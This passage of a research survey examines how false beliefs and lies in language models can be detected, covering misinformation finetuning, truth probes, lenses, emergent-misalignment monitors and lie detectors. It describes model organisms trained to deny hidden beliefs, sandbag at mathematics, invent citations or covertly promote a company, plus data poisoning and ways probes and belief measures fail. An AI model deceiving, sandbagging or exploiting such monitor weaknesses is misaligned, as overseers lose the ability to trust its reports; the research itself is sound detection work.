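The training text contained only passages about the tested facts. At four examples per step, each of the 52 facts appeared about 900 times. A real update would include much more text on other subjects, which might slow the change or partly reverse it.

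Some of the supposedly false text may also have been true. One question was what hockey players hit back and forth, with "puck" as the correct answer and "ball" as the false one. But the news passage for it was an announcement of a street hockey tournament, and street hockey players often use a ball. A model that learned to answer "ball" from such passages may have misinterpreted which kind of hockey the question was about.

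The training also damaged the models more generally. After 1,000 steps or more, some could no longer explain their false answers and produced loops of repeated words or fragments of forum posts. Asked to justify Marseille as the capital of France, one wrote about planning a long weekend there. The 3-billion-parameter models also lost between 0.12 and 0.16 on average on HellaSwag, a test of common sense scored from 0 to 1. Churina and colleagues attribute the loss to the false content, but a model of the same size that they trained without false claims lost 0.15 to 0.17 by its later checkpoints. Much of the damage at this size therefore seems to come from the narrow training, and a detector that responded to it would also flag models trained on true text.

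Standard tests might not have revealed the false beliefs. TruthfulQA scores did not change by a statistically significant amount in six of the eight combinations of model size and share of false text that the researchers tested. To find the false beliefs, a developer would have had to ask about the particular facts or use a measurement that responded to them.

### Do earlier layers keep the truth?

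Churina and colleagues also looked for the false beliefs inside the models, with a method called the logit lens. A model computes its next-token probabilities from scores called logits, which it normally calculates in a final step after the last layer. (The term has a different meaning from the logit of a probability in Smolin and Wilder's equation.) The logit lens applies the same final step to an activation from an earlier layer, which shows the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

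At each layer, the researchers subtracted the logit for the false answer's first token from the logit for the true answer's first token. At the last layer, this difference equals D for one-token answers. The table gives averages over the 52 questions for the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, when all the training text was false.

| Training step | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
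| 100 | Up to +0.54 | +0.51 |
| 1,161 | Close to zero, and still slightly positive at layer 24 | −4.78 |
| 11,610 | −0.4 to −0.6 | −7.3 |

By step 1,161, the last layer had clearly shifted towards the false answers, but the middle layers had not. If the figures reflect what each layer represents, the misinformation changed the model's answers before it changed the middle layers, so someone monitoring only those layers would have detected it too late for an early warning.

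However, the middle-layer averages are close to zero throughout. The values for individual questions had a standard deviation of about 3 to 6, so an average over 52 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, and neither +0.54 nor −0.6 is clearly different from zero. By this measure, the middle layers showed little preference for the truth even at the start, so it is hard to argue that they preserved that preference.

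Some beliefs may have changed before the first internal measurement, at step 100. By then, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on entirely false text was already answering that 5 times 6 is 25.

The strongest evidence that the retrained model preserves the truth internally comes from individual questions. When asked for the fastest animal, the model favoured "cheetah" until about layer 26, then turned sharply towards "tiger" and ended at −11.5. But when asked about a striped animal related to horses, it favoured the false answer "okapi" over "zebra" from layer 9. Churina and colleagues acknowledge that the middle-layer patterns differ between questions and cancel out when averaged.

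Even the cheetah example needs caution, because the lens gave "cheetah" a lead of about 18 at layer 0, before any attention had taken place. At that point, the activation for the prompt's last token contains no information about the rest of the question, so the lead can't reflect knowledge about animals. It must come from how that token's activation lines up with the two output words. The same problem could affect readings from other early layers. The lens could also miss the truth in a middle layer, which may represent it in a form that the final step can't read but a trained probe could.

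#### Copying activations between models

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. The researchers gave the same question to a clean model and a retrained one. At one layer, they replaced the retrained model's activation for the prompt's last token with the clean model's, then let the retrained model finish. They counted a belief as rescued if D rose from below zero to zero or above.

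Patching corrected up to 56.8 per cent of the false beliefs. It worked best between layers 29 and 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model and between layers 19 and 24 in the smallest, and had little effect in early layers. Beliefs were harder to correct when the model preferred the false answer more strongly. Churina and colleagues take these results as evidence that the damage is concentrated in late layers.

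Patching a late layer should work well wherever the damage is, because by layer 35 of 36 the clean model has almost finished computing its answer, and copying its activation comes close to copying the answer. Patching an early layer should do little, because much of the information about the question has not yet reached the last token. Neither result shows that the retrained model's own middle layers still represented the truth.

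It would be more informative to patch in the other direction, copying a middle-layer activation from the retrained model into the clean one. If the clean model still gave the true answer, the activation was at least not enough to make it give the false one. But the clean model might have recomputed the answer from the other tokens, so the researcher could also copy the activation into a prompt about a different question to check whether it contributed anything.

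Other evidence suggests that false beliefs do reach earlier layers. By a general measure of similarity, the activations of the clean and retrained Qwen models differed most in the earliest and last layers. Slocum and colleagues' truth probe used activations from a layer less than halfway through Llama 3.3 70B, and it usually classified all but the most egregious implanted claims as true. Earlier layers may therefore preserve the truth mainly when a claim is implausible. That could help explain why a model gives a wrong answer, but it wouldn't help anyone predict one.

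### Probes and probabilities across checkpoints

A probe also has to work reliably from one checkpoint to the next. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that it can. It compares pretrained models with versions further trained as assistants and finds that their truth directions are very similar. A probe trained on the pretrained model was about as accurate on the later versions as probes trained on those versions.

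By contrast, the probe that Nutter and colleagues fitted to the original Qwen3-14B became much less accurate after the model was trained on synthetic documents. Its accuracy partly recovered, to an AUROC of 0.75, after further training taught the model to conceal a hidden behaviour. Such changes in the probe's accuracy could look like changes in belief, so a researcher should also apply the probe to unrelated facts at every checkpoint. If the readings for those facts also shift, the reading for the suspect claim is much less informative.

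Early in pretraining, a probe may have little to detect. Ravfogel and colleagues measured factual recall and a truth signal in saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary web text. The probe classified the statements before a given sentence as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
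| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 120,000 | 84.2% | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

By step 10,000, the model could complete more than half of the facts, but the probe was still not much better than guessing. A myth learned at that stage could appear in the model's answers before a truth probe was accurate enough to detect it. At step 130,000, the probe's score dropped by 0.05 from one checkpoint to the next and then recovered, while factual recall kept improving, so a single unusual reading should not trigger an alarm.

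A model's answers can also change without a clear change in a probe's score. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. The score of a probe for one kind of arithmetic error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range no larger than its margin of error. Another probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the output token, with an AUROC of 0.93, so the method could detect some changes. However, the answers improved only slightly, and a similarly small change in the error signal might have gone unnoticed.

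Output probabilities have a different problem because they react to almost everything. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo-7B and measured their probability at every step. A fact's probability rose immediately after the model trained on a passage containing it, then declined until the fact appeared again. The rise was largest for the original wording, smaller for a paraphrase and smallest for questions that required combining facts. A single article containing a myth could therefore set off an alarm even if the effect soon faded. Requiring the reading to stay beyond the threshold for several checkpoints would reduce such false alarms but give less advance warning. Testing the claim's consequences as well as its wording would help to distinguish a belief from a recently memorised sentence.

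A model's answers can also get worse without misinformation, because models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining, as *LMEnt* (2025) reports. If a model stops naming Paris as the capital of France, it may have forgotten the fact. A researcher would need to see one particular false answer become more likely before blaming misinformation.

### Misinformation in ordinary training text

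Most misinformation enters a model in a huge and varied collection of text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a simulated attack that put false medical information into The Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to a summary by NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

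That figure measures something different from the 10 per cent of false text in *Layer of Truth*, which produced only 5 to 9 per cent false answers. *Layer of Truth* reports the false share of text about the tested facts, while the medical study reports the false share of all text. If only 0.01 per cent of a collection concerned a certain drug, false statements amounting to 0.001 per cent of the whole collection would make up a tenth of everything the model read about that drug. For any particular claim, the false share of the relevant text is probably the more useful figure.

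A developer could estimate this share before training begins. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between a fact's log frequency in OLMo's training text and the probability that the model recalled it correctly. If myths follow the same pattern, counting assertions and denials of each claim in the training text could give an earlier warning than any measurement of the model. The developer would need access to the text and a list of claims to count, and the counts would not show which claims the model came to believe.

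The consistency of false claims matters as well as their frequency. In Krestnikov's experiment, the largest of the small models gave correct solutions an advantage over equally common random errors, but not over errors that followed one consistent rule. Popular myths are often consistent in this way, because people repeat the same false answer and the same reasons for it. These small models learned only mathematics, so the result may not apply to a large model with much other knowledge that contradicts the myth.

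The medical study also proposed a defence that checks a model's outputs against a database of known medical relationships. This doesn't require understanding the model's internals, but it can catch a false statement only after the model has produced it.

### A lead time for a related problem

No published study appears to have measured how much earlier a model's belief in a particular false claim can be detected from its internals than from its answers. The closest result is on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the timing for that kind of change.

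The researchers first found directions in activation space for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. Then they finetuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded, every ten steps, how far the average activation had moved along each direction. Their monitor used these seven numbers to predict the share of the model's answers that would be misaligned, and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6 per cent. One of the three datasets in the final test, called "subtle misinformation", contained plausible but risky medical, legal and security advice.

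The monitor was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.989. It missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints at which the model had become dangerous by the researchers' definition, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. But it gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards. The median lead was zero, and the mean was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

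All five checkpoints counted as false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so those alarms were arguably early rather than false. The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in five. The checkpoints were also ten steps apart, which may hide cases where the activations changed shortly before the behaviour. For example, if the activations changed at step 42 and the behaviour at step 48, both changes would first appear at step 50.

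*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that harmful data engages an existing group of directions in a model's internals at the first training step. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a feature associated with a toxic persona became more active when as little as 5 per cent of the finetuning data was incorrect. That result compares different mixtures of data, so it doesn't show how quickly the feature changed. A reaction at the first step would be useful as a warning only if harmless data did not cause a similar one. In an experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, harmless finetuning moved Llama's activations 72 per cent as far as dangerous finetuning did. Their monitor could still distinguish the two because it used the pattern across all seven traits as well as the distance.

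The monitor may have given no early warning partly because Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to predict misalignment at the current checkpoint. Even a perfect version would flag misalignment exactly when the behaviour crossed the threshold. De Negri and colleagues instead trained their probes to start flagging 256 tokens before a repetition began. Developers could similarly train a monitor for false beliefs to predict the log-likelihood difference several checkpoints ahead. Its predictions from activations would have to be better than predictions from the recent trend in that difference, since otherwise developers could just track the probabilities.

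## Do the measurements hold when a model plays a role or denies what it believes?

Most measurements of belief assume that a model's answers at least roughly follow what it believes. Role-play and denial break this assumption. If a model playing a flat-earther doesn't believe the earth is flat, a sound measurement should find no such belief, whatever the model says in the role. A sound measurement should also detect a belief that a model has been trained to deny. Hidden misinformation would look like denial, but a tester whose measurement suggests it also has to rule out role-play.

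### When a model plays Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin in 1882. They chose historical figures because it is fairly clear which errors such people shared with their contemporaries. Darwin would have agreed that an invisible aether carries light but rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so if a truth probe scores them differently once the model is playing Darwin, the role is probably responsible.

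Finetuning a model to speak as the character changed what it said far more than it changed the probe's readings. The model fluently asserted that the aether exists, yet the probe's scores for such claims barely moved towards "true". When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the finetuned model usually backed down, about as readily as the original model did. In one exchange it backed down in character, saying that Darwin was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

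Heavier training had a deeper effect. Open Character Training, which tries to give a model a lasting character, raised Llama 3.3 70B's scores for the character's false beliefs and lowered its scores for modern truths the character would have rejected, such as continental drift. Models with emergent misalignment changed most. When challenged, they defended their false claims about half the time. One insisted twice that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities had done no harm. These models had not simply become stubborn, because they defended ordinary truths less often than their false claims.

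Backing down is imperfect evidence of disbelief, because the character may be modest and models also defer to users about things they do believe. But in the role-playing models, a statement's probe score predicted whether the model would defend it. This agreement between the two measures was weaker for emergent misalignment, where the models strongly defended some kinds of claim whose probe scores had hardly changed. Even light role-play lowered the probe's scores slightly less for falsehoods the character would have endorsed than for matched falsehoods the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a model that contradicts itself in different contexts is not necessarily lying, because some kinds of training actually change what it treats as true.

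### Falsehoods in the model's own words

Sturgeon and colleagues took their probe readings with the false statements in the user's message, so the model was reading claims it might never have made. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers that models had written. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered questions first as ordinary assistants and then as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and wrongly in character, which left 8,916 answers.

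The researchers labelled these answers by comparing them with the model's "default belief", which is what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Any answer that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if it suits the character. This avoids the question of whether a character's beliefs are also the model's. Von Klinski and colleagues defend the choice on the practical ground that a user receives the same false information whether or not the model shares the character's beliefs.

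They tested eight earlier probes and one of their own. The table gives some of the probes' AUROCs on Llama for ranking answers that match the default belief above answers that contradict it.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instructions | Both answers after the character's instructions | Test of obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
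| Facts following an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, plus questions the model must answer wrongly (the researchers' own) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe could score well in the first column just by recognising the instruction, because every false answer there followed an instruction to play a character and every true one followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant. For the second column, the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the character's instructions. Two of the probes in the table then did worse than chance, ranking the character's false answers above the true ones.

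The last column suggests that an inverted ranking like this may arise because the earlier probes in the table learned to detect obedience along with truth. In that test, which involves no character, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The earlier probes nearly always gave the higher truth score to the wrong answer that obeyed the rule. A character's falsehoods obey the instruction to play that character, so these probes could score them above the truth even if the model, while in character, doesn't treat them as true.

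Obedience can't be the whole explanation, though. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two others, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are other confounding properties not yet found. The result is also consistent with a real change in what the model treats as true.

The researchers trained their own probe partly on questions where they had told the model always to give the wrong answer, so the true answer differed from the one the model was told to give. They designed the probe with these tests in mind, so its perfect scores on them are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the 15 characters is better evidence, and shows that a model playing a flat-earther still carries information about what the assistant would have said. But the researchers had discarded every question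 the assistant got wrong, so the default belief was always true. The experiment therefore can't show what the probe would do with a myth that the assistant itself believes.

A probe may also detect the answer the model is about to give. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to label statements as true or false, and sometimes told them to label the statements incorrectly. Probes on the last activation before the answer could predict which word the instruction called for, whether or not that word was accurate. The researchers trained a separate probe for each instruction, and the instruction to lie always calls for the opposite of the truth. A probe trained under that instruction could therefore predict the word by detecting the coming answer, or by detecting whether the statement is true and reversing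 the result. Distinguishing these explanations requires applying a single probe under both instructions.

### A model that adopts whatever its prompt claims

A model can produce the same sentences whether it is playing a role or sincerely believes what it says. Sutradhar and Roger tried to move a model from acting out a belief to holding it. Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each implanted claim. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, placing a tag that stated the claim before each document. They wanted the model to treat any new claim in the tag as its own knowledge.

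The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag as its source. It leaves out responses that mention the tag because the original Qwen3-8B often went along with a tagged claim but said where it came from, which looks more like playing a role than believing the claim. On simple questions about claims that were not in the training set, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 per cent of new claims after similar training, but its belief rate never rose above 0.2 because it usually mentioned the tag.

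#### How the Jacobian lens works

Because a model can learn to stop mentioning the tag, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with the Jacobian lens. The logit lens ignores the layers after the one it reads, so it can miss words that those layers would have brought out. The Jacobian lens first estimates their effect:

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here h is the activation, J is a table of numbers fitted for that layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W is the table that turns final activations into word scores. J approximates how much each number in the final activation changes when a number in h changes slightly.

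Suppose, with invented numbers and no rescaling, h is (1, 0) and the score for "false" is the second number. The logit lens gives "false" a score of 0. If the later layers add twice the first number to the second, J turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), and "false" scores 2. The first number in h was already going to raise the score for "false", but the logit lens did not show this because it skips the later layers.

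At each layer, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words were on a list of 50 English and Chinese words for falsehood and confusion. They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. At the end of the tag, before any question, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false claim and 0.007 for a true one. The model trained to adopt claims averaged 0.013 for a false claim and 0.010 for a true one, so it no longer produced the signal that had distinguished them.

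The researchers fitted new lenses to the trained models, in case training had merely changed the internal encoding so that a lens fitted to the original model no longer worked. The new lenses gave the same results. But training had weakened the signal for falsehoods in the prompt generally, as well as removing it for tagged claims. When false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones.

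The lens was also poor at showing which claims the model held most firmly. After two rounds of objections from a user, the trained model still asserted the false claim in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. But the count of falsity words barely correlated with which of the trained model's claims survived the objections (0.03, where 0 means no relation). A low count may show that a model isn't internally marking a claim as false, without showing how easily it would abandon the claim when challenged.

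#### Training against a measure of belief

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for responses that a judge approved. The judge read both the reasoning and the answer, and approved a response only if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag. These criteria are almost exactly the definition of the belief rate. The rate rose further, and in some tests it matched that of models trained on a single claim. But the researchers warn that the rate had become harder to trust, because the model could have come to believe the claims more deeply or could have learned not to mention the tag.

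One of their failed runs shows that a high belief score may not reflect belief. With a higher learning rate, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and its belief rate reached 1.0, which should not be read as perfect belief. The Jacobian lens was not part of the reward, so it could still serve as separate evidence. After reinforcement learning, it predicted which claims would survive objections (a correlation of −0.37), and claims with more falsity words tended to hold up less well. A developer who trains a model until a belief measure gives the desired reading similarly needs another measure, kept out of training, to check whether the belief has changed.

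### Models that deny what they believe

Testing the opposite case requires models that believe something and say otherwise. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four detectors on two kinds of lie, defining a lie as a false statement that the speaker also believes to be false. One detector is a judge, a separate language model that reads the whole conversation, including any written reasoning, and rates its confidence that the model lied. Two are probes, which Von Klinski and colleagues later tested as well. One is the probe that learned from instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other is a new probe that examines the model's reply to "Did you lie?". The last detector uses patterns in the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that follow the suspect answer.

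To produce the simpler kind of lie, Cooney and colleagues instructed or pressured 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to give wrong answers to trivia questions they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

The harder cases came from 13 model organisms based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others invented academic citations, promoted themselves over rival models, or deliberately did badly at mathematics in English, and denied doing so. The researchers made each one by writing instructions that described the behaviour and the denial, collecting the model's responses, and training the model on those responses without the instructions.

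The table compares the detectors' median results on the two kinds of lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained denials | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
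| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained denials. The first probe looks useless there by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Much of the problem was the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe would flag only 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. A detector that catches 6 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks the rest.

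The detectors also failed for different reasons. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the written instructions for the gender secret, with no further training. The first probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they seem unsuited to this style of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same test, which makes finetuning the more likely cause of its decline on the trained models.

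#### Why the judge had an advantage

To show that their models really held the beliefs they denied, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose written reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief. In a typical response to a direct question, the model reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then does so. The judge reads that reasoning, so it was tested only on lies in which the model had already written down its belief. Its score of 0.82 is therefore little evidence of how well it would detect beliefs that a model never writes down.

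The models had learned from reasoning of this kind, so they might also have been reciting it. The researchers therefore checked for the belief in tasks unlike the training examples. To translate "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, a model has to choose between *allé* for a man and *allée* for a woman. The gender models based on the older Qwen used the gender they had been taught in 60 per cent of such tasks, and those based on the newer Qwen did so in 78 per cent. Even a firm belief would not produce 100 per cent, because some tasks could be done correctly without assuming a gender. The model trained to fail at mathematics mentioned doing so in its reasoning on 94 per cent of new problems.

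These checks are stronger than most earlier ones. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In several cases, the creators had checked only the models' behaviour. A model trained to give wrong answers when a certain phrase appears may not believe the answers are wrong, in which case a lie detector is correct not to flag them.

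### Testing a belief detector requires knowing the belief

Anyone testing a lie detector needs examples labelled as lies, and labelling an answer as a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, and Cooney and colleagues call it a form of circularity. If researchers could reliably tell what a model believes, they would already have the detector they are trying to test.

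Testers usually ask a model what it believes under a neutral prompt and assume that it holds the same belief in other contexts. Smith and colleagues describe a case where this assumption seems wrong. When Google's Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and models playing more far-fetched characters nearly always returned to their real identity when told to stop. The researchers think that the plain instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claims to be Qwen were sincere, but a tester comparing them with its answers under a neutral prompt might record them as lies.

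Using the model's written reasoning to label lies avoids this problem when the model states its belief just before denying it. But this method labels any lie that the reasoning doesn't mention as honest. A detector that only recognises text about deception could therefore get a perfect score, and the test wouldn't show that it misses all other lies.

Researchers can reduce the circularity by using one kind of evidence to establish the belief and another to test the detector. For example, they can use the French translations to establish that a model takes the user to be a woman, then test a detector on the model's denial, with the reasoning removed. Success would not be trivial, since nothing in the denial itself reveals the belief. The same method would suit misinformation. Researchers could use physics problems to establish that a model believes in inverse cube gravity, then test a probe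 on the model's denials.

Still, this only produces test cases whose beliefs show up somewhere. Researchers would have no grounds for including a belief that influenced no task, reasoning or other measurement. A detector's measured accuracy therefore applies to beliefs that another method can already find, and its accuracy on the rest has to be extrapolated. Cooney and colleagues suggest studying how much this matters. If beliefs that several methods can find are also easier for a new method to find, current tests overstate how well detectors work.

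### Why another study found better results

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on some of the same models. The team tested its probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of its own. With the models' written reasoning included, the main probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. With the reasoning removed, the main probe had 0.91 across all eight.

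Part of the difference comes from the training data. The "Did you lie?" probe was trained on each organism's answers about which country a famous city is in. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, mostly written by other models. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge is enough to tell whether the last statement is false, as when an assistant misreports a result from earlier in the conversation. Nobody has to investigate the model's beliefs to label these examples, so training avoids the circularity. The circularity returns in testing, where they kept only lies that a judge could identify from the reasoning.

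The probes also differ. Cooney and colleagues' probe uses one layer's activation for a single token, while Hollinsworth and colleagues' is a small neural network that combines six layers and every token of the final exchange. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across layers. Compared with the best of these, the larger probe accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap between the two studies. The remaining 0.10 or so must come from the data, the questions, the choice of honest answers for comparison, or the base model. The base model is a possible source because Hollinsworth and colleagues tested only the newer Qwen.

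The two studies' results are also closer than they look, because one study mainly reports balanced accuracy and the other AUROC. With a cut-off that flagged no more than 2 per cent of honest answers, the newer probe caught a median of 40 per cent of the lies. This gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the 0.65 in the earlier study. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the cut-off using each organism's own honest answers, which a tester would not have for an unfamiliar model.

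The activations also revealed no more than the model's output probabilities did. As a baseline, the researchers asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes". This baseline had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe's. For the two gender secrets, it scored 0.97 and 0.96, while the probe scored 0.81 and 0.83. The baseline can work even if an organism always answers "Yes", because "No" becomes relatively more probable after a lie.

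#### Lies, topics and roles

An honest answer in these tests is usually a denial of a hidden goal that the organism does not have, so a probe might react to the subject of the organism's training instead of to the lie. The organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves helps to separate the two. It steers customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions say that the customer has a paid business account. It has been trained to behave normally with free accounts. When asked about the goal in the business setting, the organism denied having it, and the probe separated these denials from honest answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). In the free setting, the same denials had an AUROC of 0.745, and hardly any crossed the cut-off.

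The subject was the same in both settings, so it can't explain most of the difference. The researchers suggest that the free-account persona "believes" it has no such goal. If so, a belief can be present under one set of instructions and absent under another, and a tester who uses only the second will correctly find nothing. But the 0.745 is well above chance, which may reflect the subject or some remnant of the belief.

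The organism that fails at mathematics was the one clear exception, with an AUROC of only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not believe in its hidden behaviour when nothing in the conversation brings it up. The organism was also the hardest case for a second method of reading activations, and the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. This explanation could be right, but it shows the circularity, because the probe can hardly fail if a miss can count as evidence that the belief was absent. All the lies in the test came with reasoning that mentioned the hidden behaviour, which had counted as sufficient evidence of belief for the other organisms. The higher AUROC doesn't settle the question either, because the example gives the probe a visible contradiction to detect, much like the ones it was trained on.

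Two further tests come closer to ordinary factual claims. In one, researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question with a hint that named an answer, and later asked whether it would have answered the same way without the hint. The probe did well on all but the smallest models. But a model that sincerely came to believe the hinted answer would still be wrong to say "yes", so the test is about the model's account of its reasons, not its belief in the answer.

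The other test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This suggests that the models did not believe many of those statements, because a probe that detects knowing falsehoods should not flag sincere errors. But a separate language model labelled the answers by accuracy, and nobody established what each model believed. The researchers also left out the 81 to 92 per cent of answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive.

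None of these model organisms has a hidden belief in misinformation. Their secrets concern the user or their own behaviour, and their denials are false. By contrast, a model that believes a vaccine myth but gives the accepted answer says something true. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition it is not lying, although Hollinsworth and colleagues would count its answer as a knowing falsehood because the model believes it to be false. A detector that has learned to associate lies with inaccurate statements could classify that answer as honest. To test this, researchers would need a model with an implanted myth, evidence from other tasks that it relies on the myth, and answers in which it correctly denies the myth.

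## Can a false belief be found when nobody knows which claim to test?

A probe can score "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" only after someone has written that sentence, and a physics problem can reveal the belief only if the problem involves gravity. Misinformation can concern anything, from oven temperatures to election results, so a tester with no particular claim in mind needs a way to find claims to test.

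Screening tests a model on claims from a list of known falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, keeps such a list, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes a test of ten AI tools with prompts drawn from it. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in May on ten false claims about topics in the news. In January, it had found that the chatbots repeated such claims more than 28 per cent of the time. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a tester looking for hidden beliefs would need to turn off web access. The tester would also need to add indirect questions or a probe.

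Screening a model against a list of claims misses every falsehood that isn't on the list, however long it is. For example, a catalogue of claims that people spread online won't include an error that a model picked up from a badly translated table. Lengthening the list also produces more false alarms, because the model will believe only a small share of the added claims.

Open search examines the model for anything unusual it has learned. It can find a claim that nobody thought to list, but it misses beliefs that leave no distinctive trace. The tester still has to check the results against an outside source.

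### Comparing a model before and after finetuning

One way to search is to look for what finetuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the finetuning, through a model before and after it was finetuned. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's, and averaged the differences separately for each token position.

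Averaging the differences across texts removes changes that depend on the particular text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the differences for three texts are (1.2, 2.1), (−0.9, 1.8) and (−0.3, 2.1). Their average is (0, 2). The first number rose for one text and fell for the other two, so its changes cancelled out, while the second rose by about 2 every time. A consistent shift like this on text unrelated to cakes may reveal that the model was trained on documents about cakes.

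The average difference is a list of numbers, so the researchers turned it into words with two methods, the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt made of lines that each repeat a word, such as "cat → cat" and "river → river", followed by a question mark. The researchers scale the average difference and insert it as the activation for the last token, and the model continues the pattern with a word that matches the inserted activation. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 per cent of its 20 most probable words were relevant to the finetuning.

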